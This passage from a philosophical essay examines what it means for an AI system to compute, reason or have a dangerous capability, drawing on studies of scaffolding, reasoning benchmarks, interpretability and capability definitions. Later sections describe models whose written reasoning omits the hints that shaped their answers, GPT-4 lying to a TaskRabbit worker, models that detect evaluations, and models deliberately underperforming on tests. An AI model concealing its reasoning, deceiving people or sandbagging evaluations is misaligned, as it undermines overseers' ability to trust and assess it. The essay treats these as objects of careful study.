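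The last row comes from Schuurmans (2023), *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one at a time, following a table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other, so it can run any program. Schuurmans built one from Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B and a short program, without changing the model's weights. The program stores pieces of text under names, as in a dictionary. On each cycle, it fetches a prompt containing the current rule, inserts the symbol from the current place on the tape and sends the result to the model. The model's output specifies the symbol to write, the direction to move and the prompt to fetch next.

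The machine has 15 states and two symbols, and one state ignores the symbol, which leaves 29 cases. Schuurmans tested all 29 with the model set to pick its most probable token every time, and it got each one right. Every computation is a sequence of these cases, so checking them is enough. He acknowledged that the model was brittle. He had to work hard on wording the prompts, other models failed, and he never got reliable results from instructions of the form "if, then, else".

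Neither the model nor the dictionary is universal alone. With a limited context, the model can do no more than a finite-state automaton, and the dictionary only stores text. But a table with 29 rows could replace the model and the combination would still be universal, so the result shows very little about how capable Flan-U-PaLM is. Cui and colleagues make a similar point about tools. They note that a scaffold able to run Python programs is Turing-complete (able to compute anything computable, given enough time and memory) whatever model is inside it. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans and colleagues wrote that the 2023 result was weakened by its need for outside code to interpret the model's output. Their 2024 system has no separate memory, but it still relies on a string of tokens that can grow without limit outside the model's context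 window.

*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies recurrent models, which carry a memory of fixed size from token to token. It proves that a tool with finite memory and a finite set of commands does not let these models solve any new class of problems, because a slightly larger model could do the tool's work internally. By this reasoning, a calculator that accepts only four-digit numbers adds nothing in principle, since it can return only a finite number of products, though it might help a great deal in practice. Adding one unlimited tape, however, is enough to make a recurrent model Turing-complete.

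Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that a single transformer with fixed precision can't do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, even if it writes out its steps. They also prove that a loop of such transformers with a memory and very simple tools can compute anything computable. In tests of three existing models on sums with 30 operations, each model scored 18 to 35 percentage points higher in the loop than when it answered in one go, though none of the loop's tools did any arithmetic.

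### What training finds

A limit on an architecture applies to every model with that architecture, however it was trained. Positive results are weaker because they show only that suitable weights exist. He and colleagues tested networks on a puzzle that one pass can solve perfectly in principle, but the networks that wrote no steps got only a quarter of the long examples right. In another experiment, they trained networks to write down only some of the running results, and every such network performed at chance. A four-layer network should have been able to combine two instructions in one pass easily, since one of the same depth could track about 30, so the failure seems to come from training rather than from the architecture.

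The limits have a weakness too, because they apply only to lists that are long enough and don't specify how long that is for a given model. He and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models, which are far larger than the networks they trained themselves, on their five-object problem. Without written steps, no model scored above 3%, even on lists of four instructions. The theorem can hardly explain failure on such short lists, and the models did equally badly on two puzzles that one pass can express. With written steps, the largest model got 62% of the lists of four right and 29% of the lists of eight, although in principle it could have got them all right.

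Running some of the layers several times before each token, as OpenAI's Astra reportedly does, doesn't remove the limit in theory either. If the number of repeats is fixed, the depth is still fixed. The repeats could matter a great deal in practice, though, because people rarely need to track ten million swaps.

These theorems can rule out certain claims about the model alone, but they are poor evidence that a particular model can do something. The only way to find out whether it can is to test it.

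### The room and the notebook

Philosophers were arguing about composite systems long before language models could use tools. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself locked in a room with an English rule book for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers that a native speaker would accept, though he doesn't understand Chinese. Since he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

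The "systems reply" is that Searle doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does. He is only one part of that system, which also includes the rule book, the stores of symbols and the scratch paper. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say it doesn't follow that the system wouldn't understand Chinese, because a system run in someone's head can have properties that the person lacks.

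The room resembles Schuurmans's construction, with Searle as the language model and the paper as the dictionary. Suppose the rule book is for long multiplication in numerals Searle can't read. He receives the symbols for 1,234 and 5,678 and returns the symbols for 7,006,652. Given the usual reading of the numerals, the room multiplies. Searle doesn't need to know what the symbols mean, for the reason Schweizer gave against semantic accounts. If he memorises the rules, he multiplies without knowing it.

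The systems reply works for computing, even if Searle is right about understanding. His rejoinder depends on his knowing whether he understands Chinese, but a system can multiply without knowing that it does. His memorised rule book does illustrate that moving a part inside the boundary changes what we credit with the computation. A model that has learned to multiply internally has an ability that a model with a calculator doesn't need.

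Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind* (1998), argued for drawing the boundary more widely. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, sets off after looking up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, and that the notebook is part of his mind. Their principle is that a process we would count as part of someone's thinking if it happened in the head should also count when it happens outside. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it contains without checking, and they use these conditions to avoid counting resources such as libraries as part of a reader's mind.

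Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* (2010), that being coupled to something doesn't make it part of you. They call this mistake the "coupling-constitution fallacy", and joke about a pencil that thinks two plus two is four because it is coupled to a mathematician. Another example is the metal strip in a thermostat, which expands and contracts with the room's temperature. The strip is closely coupled to the room, but the expansion takes place only in the strip. Adams and Aizawa also hold that mental states have meaning in their own right, whereas the words in Otto's notebook have meaning only because people use them that way.

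This last claim is about minds and has no bearing on whether a system multiplies, since a calculator can multiply without symbols that are meaningful in their own right. But the objection about coupling still applies. If a model calls a calculator, it doesn't follow that the calculator is part of the model, or that the model multiplies. Clark and Chalmers's principle supports, at most, counting the calculator as part of a larger system that multiplies. Adams and Aizawa could accept that, since they don't deny that a person with pencil and paper can do sums that the person alone can't.

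Otto's conditions were meant to decide whether he has a belief, but they are also a good guide to how long a claim about a deployed system will stay true. If the calculator is always available and the model reliably uses its results, it is safe to say that the system multiplies. If the user can switch the calculator off, the claim needs to mention that it is on.

### A procedure for drawing the boundary

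In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed that a part belongs to the mechanism for an activity if changing the part changes the activity and changing the activity changes the part. He calls this test mutual manipulability. He was writing about neuroscience, where researchers stimulate or damage a brain region to see how performance changes, and also give someone a task to see which regions respond.

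To apply it to a deployed system:

1. Name the task, including the form of the inputs and outputs.
2. List the parts that might contribute, from the model to the power supply.
3. Remove or alter each part, or swap it for another, and see whether performance of the task changes.
4. Change the task's inputs and see whether the part responds in a way that tracks the change.

In the calculator version of the 1,234 × 5,678 example, the task is to return the product of two four-digit numbers that a user types in. One would expect to find the following.

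| Part | If someone tampers with it | If the user types 1,235 instead of 1,234 | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Rigged to add 1, it makes the answer 7,006,653 | It works on the new digits and returns 7,012,330 | Does the arithmetic |
| Model | Made to request 1,243 × 5,678, it gives the answer to a different sum | It requests a different sum | Recognises the sum, passes it on and copies the result |
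| Scaffold code that runs tools | Disabled, it leaves the request unanswered | It carries different digits | Connects the model to the calculator |
| Power supply | Cut off, it stops everything | It supplies the same voltage | Background condition |
| Search tool | Removed, it makes no difference | It stays idle | None |

Testing in both directions distinguishes the calculator from the power supply. Both are necessary for the answer, but only the calculator behaves differently when the numbers change.

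Altering a part is often more informative than removing it. If the model can also multiply unaided, removing the calculator would leave the answer unchanged even if the calculator had been doing the arithmetic, because the model would then do the multiplication itself. If rigging the calculator to return 7,006,653 makes the answer wrong, the calculator was doing the arithmetic. If the model still outputs the correct product, 7,006,652, it has some other way to get it, or it might have detected the error from the last digit, which must be 2 because 4 × 8 ends in 2.

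Replacing the model helps to settle what it contributes. If a ten-line program that spots two numbers with a multiplication sign between them does just as well, the task needs very little from the model. If the task is instead a word problem about 1,234 crates that each hold 5,678 bolts, the ten-line program fails. The model now works out that the problem calls for multiplication, which neither the ten-line program nor the calculator can do, but the calculator still does the multiplication.

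Critics of Craver's test, such as Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter, have pointed out that you can't change a whole activity without also changing some of its parts, so the second half of the test isn't an independent experiment. Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich revised the idea in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021). In the revised version, the two kinds of experiment together show that a part lies on the causal path between the activity's input and its output. This suits software well, because engineers can log each message along the path. Craver's original test also requires the candidate to already be part of the whole, so it can't prove to Adams and Aizawa that Otto's notebook is part of his mind. People can agree on the parts of a deployed system without settling anything about minds.

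Whether the model or the whole system computes something depends on the task. The model alone decides when an arithmetic problem needs a calculator, but if the task is the multiplication itself, the calculator performs it, and so does the deployed system that contains the calculator.

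## Judging whether the system reasons

Working out that a story about crates of bolts calls for multiplication looks like a small piece of reasoning. Whether it is depends on what "reasoning" means, and people who disagree about language models often use the word differently.

### Three senses of "reasons"

Someone who hasn't memorized the answer to "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" needs two steps to work it out: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin.

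Some people say that a system reasons if it solves problems that require inference. By this standard, a system reasons if it answers "Austin" and does equally well on similar questions, however it finds the answers. Redwood Research uses the word this way in its measure of "opaque reasoning ability", as do most people who quote scores on reasoning benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

Others say that a system reasons only if its internal process follows the steps the problem requires. A system with a stored link directly from Dallas to Austin would give the right answer without reasoning in this sense. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) define logical reasoning as the process of using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. They require novelty to exclude memorised solutions.

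Philosophers often also require that the reasoner accept the conclusion because it has support. A student might copy out every line of a proof and still believe the theorem only because the teacher said so. Paul Boghossian, in *What Is Inference?* (2014), holds that someone who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. It's hard to see how anyone could test whether a language model "takes" premises to support anything. But we can test the weaker requirement that its answer change when the support changes and stay the same when something irrelevant changes. For example, a model asked for the capital of Texas should change its answer if the question is about a novel in which the capital has moved to Houston, but not if the user merely mentions having always liked Houston.

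Correct answers are direct evidence that a system solves problems, but only indirect evidence that it goes through the steps or responds to support. Showing that it goes through the steps requires looking inside it or interfering with it, and showing that it responds to support requires varying the support.

### Changing the names, numbers and clauses

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 maths word problems for schoolchildren. The questions are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same steps. They kept the numbers small so that arithmetic wouldn't be the main difficulty. In further versions, they added clauses that required more work, or a single clause that had no effect on the answer.

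They tested 25 models, which saw eight worked examples before each question and wrote out their working. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of them:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
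| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions lowered scores fairly little. Phi-3-mini's score fell by 4.3 points, but on 100 questions a model whose true accuracy is 85% will score at least 3.6 points above or below that figure about a third of the time by chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues found the falls statistically significant for most models, using a test that treats the score on the original questions as exact. Ivanova and colleagues objected that the original questions are also a sample, and that the falls are no longer significant once the test allows for this. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that this follows if one accepts those assumptions. Still, for 21 of the 25 models the original score was on the high side of the scores for the new versions, as one would expect if some of the original questions had leaked into the training data.

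Luck can't explain the effect of adding an irrelevant clause to a question. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Another question gave today's prices and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year, and o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training data and don't reason.

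I think that goes too far, at least for the stronger models, though "pattern matching" may be a fair description of Phi-3-mini.

The wrong answers count against the claim that these models respond only to support, because the answers changed when nothing relevant had. They are weaker evidence about whether the models go through the needed steps, since o1-mini's written working contains every step the kiwi problem needs and one unnecessary step. Schoolchildren might make the same mistake, because school problems usually include only numbers that are needed. Their scores on the same questions would show whether the mistake separates models from people who can reason.

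These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores shouldn't support any claim about a current model. Even in the table, o1-preview did as well with two extra clauses as without them. The test design is still useful because it checks cases that did not occur, which is one of the four tests of firmness, and anyone can write new irrelevant clauses for a new model.

### Making a puzzle bigger

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave models puzzles that get harder as one adds pieces. They mainly tested "reasoning models", which developers train to write out their working at length before they answer.

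The Tower of Hanoi is the best known of the four puzzles. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move eight disks, the player moves the top seven to the spare peg, moves the largest, then moves the seven back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so five disks take 31 moves and eight take 255.

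In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two rows of counters along a line. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues ran each size of puzzle 25 times per model, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds solved none. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, they also wrote out less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no meaningful difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models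 lack reasoning abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

### Output limits, impossible puzzles and tools

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that he credits Claude Opus with mostly writing, blamed the experiment's design.

He pointed out that a long solution may exceed the output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a 13-disk solution would need about 82,000 tokens. Model outputs sometimes ended early, with length stated as the reason. Small errors also add up, so a model that gets 99.99% of tokens right has less than a 37% chance of producing 10,000 tokens without a mistake.

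The output limit can't fully explain the collapse, since Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed well below it. Shojaee and colleagues replied, in a revised version, that with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. A model that stopped to save space would leave its list unfinished rather than make a wrong move early on. A constant error rate per move doesn't explain the collapse either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks. If that means 95%, and an error was equally likely at every move, it should have solved eight disks about two-thirds of the time. It did so less often, so its error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle.

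Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was stronger. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the original study marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes. They added that most models already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and suggested that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle in training.

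Lawsen also asked four models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but says he ran too few trials for strong statistics. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data. They compare using tools here to using software in an exam that tests integration by hand.

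The two sides are partly talking about different systems. A model with something to run its program can solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, even if the model alone can't list the moves. The program also shows that the model can supply a rule that works for any number of disks. But the puzzle is so famous that the model may have remembered the rule rather than worked it out, so a newly invented puzzle would be a better test.

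### What later runs found

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output-length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, with ten runs per setting. The model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies working in dialogue did worse, struggling from four disks upwards. They often made legal moves back and forth without finishing the puzzle.

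The results on River Crossing were very different once the researchers used only solvable versions. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle is easier because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone across in 197 crossings. With three seats, no such routine can exist, because it would also work for six pairs, and that puzzle has no solution. So the number of moves is a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle takes.

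Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, separated planning from execution by giving the strategy to GPT-5.2, o4-mini and two other models, which had no tools. In one arrangement, a program called the model separately for each move and showed it only the current position. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate per step never exceeded 8%, which is low enough for a vote among several attempts to correct most mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues used such voting in 2025 to complete a 20-disk tower, which takes more than a million moves.

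Voting worked less well on Checker Jumping. Errors clustered at a few positions where a model was wrong more than half the time, so voting selected the wrong move. Different models failed at largely different positions, which suggests that the weakness lies in each model rather than in the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé then had the models predict eight moves ahead whenever attempts disagreed, and combined predictions made from neighbouring positions. With this change, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 counters a side (195 moves) in 76% of runs, and GPT-5.2 solved it with 17 a side (323 moves) in 80%. Both models ran at low reasoning effort, so these results don't establish the upper limit of what they can solve.

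The collapse that Shojaee and colleagues observed was therefore real, but with a different scaffold it may occur only on much longer tasks. In the later successes, software divided the task, kept track of the position and counted the votes. These successes are evidence that the whole system can carry out a long procedure, but they don't show that the model could have found the procedure, since the prompt contained it.

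### Looking for the intermediate steps

A correct answer to a puzzle doesn't show how the system reached it. Shojaee and colleagues examined the written working of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones, while on harder puzzles it found the correct solution late or never. But written working is part of the model's output and may differ from the process inside the network.

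In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku from units that tend to correspond to something recognisable, such as a place, and traced which units influenced which. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the model's internal activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

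A stored link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that result. The result is much better evidence of an intermediate step than a correct answer alone, because it shows that the answer depends on the step. Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, as well as the longer one. The model seems to have both reasoned and remembered, so the question of which it "really" did may have no single answer.

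Researchers also traced how a model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out that it must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one, which is how people add but not what the network had done. The network still went through intermediate steps, so a test for reasoning shouldn't require the steps in a textbook.

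Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the substitute doesn't reproduce everything in the original network. Failing to find a step is therefore weak evidence that the step is missing. A few well-understood prompts also can't establish how often a model takes the longer path. To show that Astra went through each step of Subramani's questions, someone would need to swap the steps inside its network in the same way.

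### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

If a model's account of simple addition can be wrong, its longer written reasoning might be wrong too. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one answer, or the answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

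So the written reasoning usually left out something that had changed the answer. This is a problem for anyone who reads it to learn why a model reached a conclusion. It does less to weaken the claim that the model responds to support, because a professor's opinion is some evidence and a sensible person might rely on it too.

The result also doesn't show that written reasoning generally plays no part in producing the answer. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but when a task is too long for the network to do internally, as with long lists of swaps, the model has to do part of the work in the text. Testers can check whether the model is using its written working by altering a line, as with the rigged calculator, and seeing whether the error carries through to the final answer.

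### Lessons from ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warn against reading too much into this kind of behaviour. They criticise research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers don't want, and compare that research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings, but nobody had worked out how often such a pair of signs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's longest sequence was a 16-sign request for an orange, with little or no grammar.

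Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in work on AI, including reliance on anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a CAPTCHA. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Anyone who claims that GPT-4 reasoned its way to the plan is therefore crediting it with some of the researcher's reasoning.

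Their advice also applies to sceptics. The kiwi question on its own is an anecdote, and a sceptic could easily collect silly mistakes from a model that is nearly always right. The kiwi question is useful evidence only alongside thousands of other questions and a control version without the irrelevant clause.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to words such as "knows", "pretends" and "understands" when the experiment supports only a weaker claim. In one study, models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use, and the researchers concluded that models often know when someone is evaluating them. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to saying that an image classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can sort photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes. They accept that mental vocabulary is hard to avoid and sometimes reasonable, but they ask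 researchers to show that what the word implies is true of the system. "Deceives", for example, implies that the system has accurate information while it gives out false information.

### A qualified use of "representation" and "reasoning"

We can follow that advice and still use some of the vocabulary. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines "representation" in a way that is strict enough to test and doesn't assume that a model has a mind. On his account, an internal state represents something if it meets four conditions, which the Texas example illustrates.

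1. The state carries information about the thing. Yetman measures this by how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, written I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H is the amount of uncertainty. If questions are equally likely to concern any of four US states, the uncertainty is 2 bits. An internal pattern that differs for each state removes all of it and carries 2 bits. A pattern that is the same for all four carries none.
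2. The system can use the information in a way that fits its content. Someone who uses a map of Toronto only to soak up spilled milk isn't using what it says about the streets.
3. Using the information makes possible behaviour that holds up under small changes, such as a different city or a reworded question.
4. The state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour. A map also carries information about the ink at the printing works, but that plays no part in finding the way.

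The California swap is good evidence for the second and fourth conditions. Evidence for the third would require many more questions than the one about Dallas. Yetman argues that representations partly drive the behaviour of language models, but he takes no position on whether the models have beliefs or understanding.

We can extend his approach to reasoning. In a qualified sense, a system reasons about a class of problems if it represents the intermediate results, if each result depends on the earlier ones in the right way, and if the answer depends on them. This definition excludes a list of stored answers and leaves open whether the system is conscious. Researchers can check whether a system meets it in two independent ways, by varying the questions and by altering the system's internal states. The claim that a system reasons can be about as firm as the claim that a glass is fragile, but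 only if we specify the class of problems.

### A checklist

Anyone who makes or judges such a claim should be able to fill in one row of this table.

| What "reasons" means | Test | Result that would count against it | Model or system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It solves problems that call for inference | New problems, with changed names, numbers and sizes, after checking that each has a solution | Accuracy falls sharply when only the surface details change | Whatever took the test, including any written working, tools or voting |
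| It goes through the needed steps | Alter an intermediate step, inside the network or in the written text | The answer stays the same, with no sign that the system corrected the change | The model if the steps are in its activations, the model and its text if they are written, the whole system if other software carries them out |
| It accepts conclusions because they have support | Change the evidence, then separately add something irrelevant | The answer ignores the evidence or follows the irrelevant addition | The whole system if a scaffold filters the evidence or checks the answer, otherwise the model |

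For the Dallas question, a claim that passes the checklist might be: "With no tools or written working, this model answers questions about the capitals of US states by first identifying the state." It would count against this claim if researchers replaced the model's internal pattern for the state with another state's, across many such questions, and the model still named the original capitals.

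## Stating what it means to have a dangerous capability

To test whether a system can find flaws in a bank's software, testers have to settle what "can" means, but not whether the system reasons about the flaws. People use the word for a system that succeeded once, for one that succeeds every day, and for one that refuses every request but would succeed if it complied.

### What "can" means

A system has a capability only if it succeeds reliably, because a single success on a task might be luck. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate this with an imagined program called UNIFORM, which picks every token at random, whatever the input. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of producing any given text, including a working attack on a bank, but there is hardly anything it is capable of doing.

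A single failure might be due to the setting. Someone who can spot forged Ming vases will miss a few in a dark room, and a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another. So perhaps a model can do something if it does it reliably under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most people who work on these models have this in mind.

They reject it because reliable success can be a coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will give the right answer every time without adding the numbers. A more common case is a model that has memorised the answers to a public test and can't solve new questions of the same kind.

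Their own proposal adapts an idea that philosophers have applied to people since the early twentieth century, that you can do something if you would do it if you tried. Under what they call the conditional analysis of model abilities, a model can do X if there are some background conditions in which, over many instances of X, it reliably succeeds when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X.

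### Trying without a mind

"Trying" normally implies an intention, and it is unclear whether language models have intentions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) argues that these models have robust internal representations, but leaves open whether they have the robust dispositions to act that beliefs, desires and intentions require. Summerfield and colleagues point out that prompts can make the same model play many different roles, so even if there were intentions, it would be hard to say whose they were.

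Harding and Sharadin use a behavioural test to avoid the problem. An output is directed at a task if it changes when something relevant to the task changes, and stays the same when something irrelevant changes. If a model's output is directed at adding 23 and 34, changing 23 to 24 should change it, while rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" shouldn't. The model instructed to output 57 fails the test because its output doesn't depend on the numbers. An output can pass the test and still be wrong, so a model can try to do a task and fail.

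To evaluate a model, they would run many instances of the task under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that fail this test, and count the successes among the rest. Discarding makes sense for refusals, because a reply of "I can't help with that" isn't evidence that a model is bad at writing attack code.

But discarding outputs can also hide real mistakes. An irrelevant clause led o1-mini to subtract the five small kiwis. Read literally, the test implies that o1-mini wasn't trying to solve the problem, so its mistake wouldn't count against it. A model could get a perfect score because testers had discarded its errors. Harding and Sharadin recommend fixing the test in advance and being cautious if a model "tries" on only a narrow range of instances. Testers should also publish how many outputs they discarded and the score with those outputs counted as failures.

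Harding and Sharadin acknowledge other limits. Researchers can't use behaviour to distinguish two abilities that produce the same outputs in all conditions. For a task such as translation, nearly any change to the text is relevant, so there is almost nothing irrelevant to vary. In cases like these, researchers may have to look inside the model.

Some scientists want a stricter rule, under which behaviour is evidence of a cognitive ability only if some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) examines this view. The rule matters a great deal for a capability such as deception, since the word implies something about what the system believes, but much less for finding software flaws, since testers can check whether an attack that exploits a flaw works.

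### How reliable, and in what conditions

No single success rate separates having a capability from lacking it. Harding and Sharadin note that a single situation in which a model produces hate speech may be enough to worry us. A low success rate can also be dangerous when attempts are easy to repeat. An attack that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. The same success rate is much less dangerous if every failed attempt takes weeks of work or alerts the target.

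Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network as the model. They treat the prompt, the method of choosing tokens and even the way software splits text into tokens as background conditions. On their account, a model has a capability if it shows that capability under at least one combination of these conditions.

This criterion becomes too easy to meet once the background conditions can include tools. If they include a calculator, the model's answers change with the digits, don't change with the wording and are nearly always right, so the model counts as able to multiply, although the calculator does all the arithmetic. Similarly, if they include a library of ready-made attacks, any model that can search the library counts as able to attack.

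The remedy is to make the claim about the deployed system. Harding and Sharadin allow for this. They would treat a feature as part of the model if testers hold it fixed in every evaluation, and they regard a complex scaffold as creating a new model. The background conditions are then whatever can still vary, such as the user's instructions, the running time and access to the internet.

They leave open how to test for trying in systems built around a language model. One could apply their test to a whole series of actions. If testers move a flaw to a different file, a system directed at finding it should end up looking in that file. If testers only rename the project, its search should change little.

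### Rival definitions

An old objection to the conditional analysis is that someone may be unable to try. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model trained so that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that training had removed the ability. They suggest that a model has a capability only if it is reasonably likely to do something that would lead to success. This makes having a capability a matter of degree, which seems right. A capability that appears once in a billion prompts hardly matters, unless someone can retrain the model.

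*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two definitions of capability that don't mention trying. On the first, which it calls a "domain" conception, a model has a capability if its outputs match the right function over a stated set of inputs, such as addition over all pairs of two-digit numbers. This is easy to check, but a model that had memorised all 8,100 sums would qualify. On the second, a model can add if it contains any circuit (a group of connected units) that can perform addition, even if the circuit is never active. A model that never attempts hate speech could therefore still be capable of it. This definition is useful to someone worried about later retraining, but applying it requires finding the circuit.

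Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, define dangerous capability as a model's ability to move an adversary from having access to the model towards causing harm. They measure what the model knows, how well its refusals withstand repeated attempts to get round them, and how usable its output is once it complies. Refusal training makes a model less dangerously capable on this definition, but usually not on Harding and Sharadin's.

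There is room for both definitions. Jin and colleagues' tells us what an outsider could get from the model as its developer offers it, and the conditional analysis tells us what would happen if the refusals stopped working. Their results are a good reason to report the two separately. Among 12 commercial models tested on chemistry and biology, some with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted, and the models that resisted best didn't give less usable answers when they complied. (An AI judge did the scoring. It ranked answers in roughly the same order as human experts but gave scores about 20 points higher out of 100, so Jin and colleagues use it only for rankings.)

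### Packing, refusals and finks

Voudouris (2026) treats capabilities as dispositions, like fragility, and argues that average benchmark scores don't measure them properly. The comparison with fragility is helpful because philosophers have spent decades studying cases in which something has a disposition but doesn't show it.

Packing can stop a dropped glass from breaking, but on the usual view the glass is as fragile as ever. Philosophers call the packing a mask. Harding and Sharadin say the same about a content filter that catches every harmful output before it reaches the user. The model keeps its capability, but the combined system of model and filter lacks it.

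Refusal training is a harder case because it changes the weights. It might leave a dangerous capability in place but keep the model from using it, as packing protects a glass that is still fragile. Or it might reduce the capability, as toughening makes the glass less fragile. Harding and Sharadin think that it mostly changes how often a model tries a dangerous task. It changes the weights little compared with earlier training, further training easily undoes it, and suitable prompts get round it. On that evidence, it is more like packing. Training that was hard to undo would be closer to toughening.

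Other obstacles appear only when someone tests for the disposition. In *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994), the philosopher C. B. Martin described a device called an electro-fink, which can make a live wire go dead the instant anything touches it. The wire is live until then, but nobody who touches it will get a shock. Conditions that remove a disposition in this way are now called finks.

A model that deliberately underperforms on tests is the natural counterpart, but the match is inexact because its weights stay the same during the test and it keeps the capability. On the conditional analysis, the model isn't trying. An online service that passes any suspicious request to a weaker model would be a closer match. The service loses the capability whenever someone tries to use it, though a thief who copied the stronger model's weights would have it.

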